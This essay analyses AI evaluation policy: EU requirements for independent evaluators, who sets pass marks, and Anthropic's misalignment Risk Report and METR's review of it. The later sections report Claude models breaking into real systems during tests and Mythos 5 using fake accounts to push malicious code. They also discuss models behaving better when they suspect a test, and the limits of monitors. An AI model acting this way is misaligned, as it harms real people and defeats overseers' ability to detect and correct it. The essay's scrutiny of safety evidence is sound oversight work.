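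The appendix also requires evaluations by qualified, independent outsiders. A developer can skip these evaluations if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it has searched properly and found nobody suitable. Under the second exception, a very demanding definition of a suitable evaluator could exempt developers by leaving them with nobody to appoint.

In July 2026 the AI Office proposed a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, summarises a workshop about the proposal with experts from 19 organisations. Evaluators should have expertise in the relevant risk and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Financial independence is difficult when the developer pays for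 the evaluation, as employers do for audits in New York. The AI Office chose the workshop participants partly for their experience of evaluating models, so some may have commented on criteria that will later apply to them. The AI Office describes the proposal as its current view, which may change.

### Should a standard set the pass mark?

Critics object that the standards certify a company's procedures more than its results. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026) fits this description. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Its annex on setting such criteria for fundamental rights is "informative", meaning it gives guidance but adds no requirements.

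Defenders reply that the right threshold depends on what a system is used for, and that inspectors can check a procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) praises the quality management standard for turning legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified".

The emergency program shows why a single threshold could do harm. Suppose the provider can adjust how readily the program raises an alert, and a region receives 10,000 calls a year, 100 of them about cardiac arrests.

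| | More alerts | Fewer alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests caught | 95 | 85 |
| Cardiac arrests missed | 5 | 15 |
| False alarms | 990 | 198 |

The first setting catches ten more arrests than the second and causes 792 more false alarms, or about 79 for each extra arrest. A city with spare ambulances might accept that. In a rural area with two ambulances, a false alarm could delay help for someone having a stroke, so the second setting might save more lives. The defenders are right that a European rule requiring every such program to catch 90% of arrests would prohibit the second setting.

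That doesn't mean the provider should choose the threshold without a common reference point. Suppose another company's program catches only 72% of arrests, and the company sets its threshold at 70%. It could record its reasons and document that it made the decision before the test. An inspector could verify all of this and still not know whether 70% is good enough. The draft tells providers to consider the state of the art, and an authority could argue that 70% is not an "appropriate" level of accuracy. But the authority would have to find its own basis for comparison, which a standard could have supplied.

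The choice of metric matters as much as the threshold. Suppose the first company repeats its test with 500 recorded calls reporting cardiac arrests. The program detects 423 of the 450 from fluent speakers (94%) and 37 of the 50 from people who speak the language poorly (74%). Overall it detects 92% and passes. The Act requires providers to look for bias in their data, but they have to disclose performance for particular groups only "when appropriate". If the provider discloses only the 92%, the ambulance service may not discover the difference when it assesses the effects on fundamental rights.

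The Act requires a pass mark but lets the provider choose both the mark and the metric, whereas New York prescribes the metric and sets no pass mark. A standard for emergency software could prescribe the metrics and require a pass mark, which could vary by region. It could also require a minimum number of recordings, separate results for less fluent callers, and a comparison with dispatchers working without the program.

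### Who should make the value judgements?

Whether one extra arrest caught is worth 79 false alarms is a value judgement, and critics do not want private committees to make such choices. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. According to CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process*, the group claimed that CEN and CENELEC do not have to publish participants' names or meeting minutes, and that the Commission had not ensured a balance of interests.

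The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) states that transparency is a key principle of standard-setting and part of a mandatory code of conduct. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, nevertheless asked the Commission to improve transparency around the AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The EU's top court ruled that an "overriding public interest" justified disclosing harmonised standards (Euronews, 2024). The finished texts should therefore be easier to obtain now, but they don't show who argued for which clause.

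Adding thresholds to the risk standard would address the criticism that they are missing but strengthen the criticism about secrecy, because the committee would be making more value judgements in private. Since the standard leaves thresholds out, the provider's management makes those judgements instead, and it is even less accountable to the public.

The ambulance service is a better choice than either for the emergency program, because it knows how many ambulances it has and answers to elected officials. To choose a setting well, it needs the program's results at several settings, and it could require the seller to disclose them as a condition of purchase.

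The argument that inspectors can check procedures holds only if inspections take place, and for most of the uses on the Act's list, the first outside check will come after the sale, if at all. Except in areas such as policing and migration, providers must register these systems in a public database together with their instructions for use. Anyone will therefore be able to look up the accuracy that the provider of the emergency program declares, but only the authorities can require the provider to show its test records.

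## Anthropic's risk report and METR's review of it

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, concluded in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of 15 July 2026. A model is misaligned if it pursues goals or takes actions that its developer did not intend and would not accept. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR, which ran the coding studies described earlier, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

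Anthropic has to argue from indirect evidence about this risk. The catastrophe has never happened, so nobody can measure the risk the way Waymo measures crashes.

### Eight premises

The argument covers two models, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased successor known as Model 2. Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The danger is that a model with access to an organisation's systems could tamper with those systems or with the organisation's decisions, making a later disaster more likely. For example, it might alter the results of safety research. Anthropic considers eight such pathways, which also include interference in a government's decisions and a model running without supervision.

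In simpler words, its premises are:

1. The models are unlikely to be able to carry out serious misconduct without Anthropic noticing.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is unlikely to do great harm.
3. The models are very unlikely to have a severe, undiscovered misalignment that affects their behaviour in most situations.
4. The expected harm from a severe, undiscovered misalignment that appears only in certain situations is low.
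5. If known or situation-specific misalignment led to an attempt at catastrophic harm, safeguards would probably prevent the harm.
6. If a model were misaligned in most situations, safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent the harm.
7. The eight pathways cover the dangers well enough.
8. The risk that somebody has deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

The first premise supports several of the others. Anthropic has found no severe hidden misalignment, but that is reassuring only if its tests and monitoring would have revealed it. If there is a 5% chance that hidden misalignment exists, a 10% chance that it would lead to a catastrophic attempt, and a 20% chance that safeguards would then fail, the risk is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.1%.

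If the models can conceal more than Anthropic believes, clean test results are weaker evidence and monitoring catches less. The first figure might then be 20% and the last 80%, which gives a risk of 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 1.6%. In this invented example, an error in one premise multiplies the final figure by 16.

### The evidence for each premise

**Capability tests** support the first premise. A safety argument needs an upper limit on what a model can do, but most tests establish only a lower limit. METR (2026) tried to find an upper limit for Mythos 5 before its release, using 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but could not. The model solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions and made poor choices in an open-ended research task. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research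 projects lasting several weeks.

**Behavioural tests** support the second, third and fourth premises. Anthropic looks for misconduct in many test scenarios, and argues that earlier models with similar training showed no severe misalignment across situations. Its researchers have also deliberately trained models to misbehave, and the misbehaviour was easy to spot. This is evidence that the tests can detect some misalignment, but misalignment that arises by accident might look different. The argument from earlier models also depends on the first premise, since Anthropic would have had to notice any misalignment in them.

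Some misalignment in Claude models is already known. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error made this false. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. SiliconANGLE reports that such incidents led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August.

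Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that, in a separate incident during testing by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 35%). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. AISI had switched off the usual safeguards and allowed internet access, so the 21% figure is not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. But Anthropic had not yet studied the transcripts when it published its risk report, so the evidence for the second premise was incomplete.

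**Monitoring** supports the fifth and sixth premises. Automated systems read records of the models' work inside Anthropic and flag suspicious actions. Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model would probably need several attempts to do catastrophic harm, that many of these attempts would happen where the company monitors, and that it would detect at least one and act in time.

Suppose that 80% of attempts take place on monitored systems and that the monitor detects half of those. Anthropic would then detect 40% of attempts, and its chance of detecting at least one of five attempts would be 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%. This calculation assumes that the detection of each attempt is independent of the others. If the monitor always misses a certain kind of action, five such actions are no more likely to be detected than one.

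The summer's incidents partly test how well Anthropic can find misconduct. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while assembling material for METR, Anthropic came across transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

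The wider search makes it less likely that many similar incidents remain undiscovered. But finding all four known incidents is a weak test of the method, because a search that detects only half of all incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. The January incident also took about seven months to be discovered, which would be too late to prevent many kinds of harm. But it happened in a test environment built by an outside company, so the delay is weak evidence of how quickly Anthropic's monitoring catches misconduct in internal use.

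**Safeguards** that act before or during an attempt also support the fifth and sixth premises. They include isolated environments for running models, reviews of code changes, classifiers that block suspicious actions, and security for the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs).

The last two premises rest mostly on judgement. Anthropic argues that few people would want to build in a misalignment deliberately, and that doing so undetected would be difficult. It can support the completeness of its list of eight pathways only by pointing to the care it took in drawing up the list, because no test can show that a list of dangers is complete.

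### How a conclusion can be right when the evidence for it is weak

Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still tended to agree that the risk was low.

These views are compatible. In the fictitious medical practice from the background section, a nurse might read every message within an hour, however the AI tool marks it. The practice could then rely on the nurse to conclude that the tool is unlikely to harm anybody, while rejecting the vendor's 95% accuracy as evidence of this. If she later stops reading the messages marked "routine", the practice needs better evidence about the tool, even though the tool has not changed.

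For Anthropic's models, one can write the risk as

risk = chance that the model is able × chance that it would try × chance that nobody stops it

where each chance assumes the conditions before it. If there is only a 2% chance that the model is able to cause a catastrophe, the risk cannot exceed 2%, even if the model would certainly try and every safeguard would fail. A reviewer who is confident about the first factor does not need good evidence about the other two.

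If a later model has a 50% chance of being able to cause the harm, the other two factors must multiply to no more than 4% to keep the risk at 2%. Anthropic would then need strong evidence from alignment tests, monitoring and safeguards, but METR found the evidence from these sources inadequate.

Anthropic's defenders could reply that a best guess is all anyone can offer about an event that has never happened, and that the company openly lists the limits of its case. These include the possibilities that models are better at acting covertly than it believes and that their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they grow. This is a fair defence of the decision to keep using the July models, but it does not support the same decision for a much more capable model.

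METR had raised similar concerns before, though in 2025 it agreed that the risk from an earlier generation of models was low, partly because their capabilities were limited. In March 2026, METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was that evaluation awareness might weaken Anthropic's alignment assessment (METR, 2026). In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that an earlier report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from models automating research was very low.

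Limited capabilities are becoming a weaker source of reassurance. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Anthropic wrote, in a passage about Model 2 quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

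Better tests might therefore be needed to tell when a model has crossed a risk threshold. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met when progress is twice as fast as it was before AI began to speed it up. In August the company said its models had not reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low in July but considers it plausible that the models had already reached the threshold. In a November filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had now met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

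### What a pass is worth if the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness weakens evidence because a model might behave better when it suspects it is being tested, so an unsafe model could pass a test it would otherwise have failed. This is one of the problems that evaluators should look for under the government guidance.

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much this can matter. Before the test, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is unsafe. If safe models pass 99% of the time, then

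chance that a model which passes is unsafe = (0.1 × u) / (0.1 × u + 0.9 × 0.99)

where u is the share of unsafe models that pass. The table applies this to 1,000 imaginary models, of which 100 are unsafe.

| | Unsafe models pass 90% of the time | Unsafe models pass 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models that pass | 90 | 20 |
| Safe models that pass | 891 | 891 |
| Chance that a model which passes is unsafe | 90 / 981 = 9.2% | 20 / 911 = 2.2% |
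| Chance that a model which fails is unsafe | 10 / 19 = 53% | 80 / 89 = 90% |

Passing a test that most unsafe models also pass lowers the chance that a model is unsafe only from 10% to 9.2%, while passing a test that most unsafe models fail lowers it to 2.2%. Safe models pass both tests at the same rate, so an evaluator cannot learn how informative a test is by running it only on models that are probably safe. The evaluator also needs to know how often unsafe models pass, which is why Anthropic's experiments with deliberately misaligned models are relevant.

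Even on the poor test, a failure raises the chance that the model is unsafe to 53%. Mythos 5's misconduct in AISI's test is therefore stronger evidence about that model than a clean result would have been.

Repeating a test does not necessarily help. If unsafe models have an independent 20% chance of passing each of two tests, a model that passes both has about a 0.5% chance of being unsafe. But if an unsafe model would recognise both tests for the same reason and behave the same way in each, that chance stays near 2.2%, about where it was after the first pass.

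In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A safe model can also recognise a test, and would behave the same way without one, so this result does not show that the model was unsafe or that it behaved well only because it suspected a test.

A figure as high as 96% makes it hard to tell whether the model's behaviour depends on the suspicion, which is the important question. In 500 test cases, only about 20 would lack such reasoning. Even if the model behaved well in all 20, its true rate of misconduct without suspicion could be as high as 14%. Those 20 cases might also differ from the rest in other ways, such as being simpler, and some may involve unspoken suspicion.

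The result would be less worrying if the model also suspected a test in most of its ordinary work, because its suspicion would then do little to distinguish tests from real use. Checking this would require records of real use, which are also valuable because they show what the model does when nobody has staged the situation.

The same uncertainty underlies a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI. Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. Better training would make a model less likely to be unsafe, whereas recognition would increase the share of unsafe models that pass. Either would be expected to raise the pass rate, so the pass rate alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

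### What METR saw and what the public can see

METR's access to Anthropic changed considerably between its October and November reviews.

| | October review of misalignment risk | November assessment of the pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| What METR used | Anthropic's internal version of the risk report | A private version of the report and extensive other non-public data |
| Anthropic's stated rights | To veto publication and redact any part | To redact non-public information |
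| What Anthropic redacted | Nothing | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as relatively lightweight. They made small changes after comments from Anthropic but did not change their conclusions. Anthropic did not use its veto over publication, but the veto is still a weakness because an unfavorable review could go unpublished, as some of New York's hiring audits did. This review was critical and was published, so suppression of bad news cannot explain its conclusions.

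By November, METR had much more evidence but could show readers a smaller share of it. It was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

Anthropic said it made the November redactions to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Anthropic gave similar reasons for redactions in its 2025 pilot report. For that report, it let METR read all the redacted text and asked it to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

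These reasons are legitimate, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk the report is about. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider cannot tell which purpose a particular deletion serves. Asking the evaluator to comment on the redactions, as in 2025, is a sensible check.

Heavy redaction is avoidable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. But the subjects differ, and evidence about the speed of a company's research may be more sensitive than evidence about its safeguards.

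The November redactions matter more because, as METR acknowledges, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. If the evidence had pointed clearly in one direction, readers would lose little by relying on METR's summary. A second opinion is most useful when evidence is ambiguous, but other researchers cannot form one without seeing the redacted material.

### Access, money and independence

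In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff now have company equipment, office space and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its results, though Anthropic can require some redactions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

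The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is a useful warning about such arrangements. An evaluator working inside Anthropic can collect evidence, but its presence does not make the models safer or show that they are safe. Others can judge the results only if the evaluator states what it looked for, how it looked and what it found. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, likewise says evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

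In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who worked on a METR investigation of an OpenAI incident, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outside scientists could then check the evaluators' judgement and would need to trust only that the evaluators are not lying. This would also make it harder for an AI company to get away with choosing an overly friendly evaluator. Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff make complete openness impossible.

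Anthropic says that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. The EU sets a similar condition for outside evaluators of general-purpose models. METR, a nonprofit that asks for donations, said on its website in 2025 that it had accepted no funding from AI companies, although it used free computing credits. That makes it more financially independent than New York's hiring auditors, whose clients pay them.

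*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. The article quotes METR's disclosure of ties other than money: some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. The article adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

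The social ties are a conflict of interest, but METR's published criticism is evidence that they have not made METR a mouthpiece for Anthropic. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR can call a report inadequate but the arrangement does not require Anthropic to delay a model as a result. An evaluator that can lose its access also has a reason to be cautious in its criticism, even if it never holds back.

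Anthropic's risk report also contains a review by Claude. Claude may have caught errors, but its review cannot count as independent evidence because Claude's own trustworthiness is in question.

### Should outside assessment be compulsory?

Interest in mandatory, or at least more regular, assessment grew in the United States in 2026. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys state and federal bills, executive actions and industry proposals. One result of this interest is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories, including Anthropic, pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge leaves open who chooses the evaluator, what the evaluator is allowed to see and what happens if it finds a problem.

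The Center for Democracy and Technology expects outside assessment to reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise. It also warns that tests often fail to measure what assessors want them to, that it is hard to predict how people will use a system, and that there is little agreement on the main risks. A law could require a developer to give outside assessors access without solving any of these problems.

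Cotra objects that verification is premature. Financial auditors check specific figures against settled rules, but AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are mostly too general to prove or disprove. There are also no settled methods for testing whether a model would try to undermine human control. Cotra would therefore have outside groups investigate open questions and publish the evidence, which could later become the basis for standards.

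That is a good reason not to write a pass mark into law yet, but a law could still guarantee an evaluator's access, protect its right to publish its conclusions, and require the evaluator to list any redactions that affected them. Those rules would help with Cotra's investigations as much as with a formal audit, and they would address Gyges's complaint that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at will. A legislature could also require developers to state, before each assessment, what evidence would change their conclusion. Anthropic, for example, might have to name the capability at which it will stop relying on its models being too weak to cause a catastrophe.
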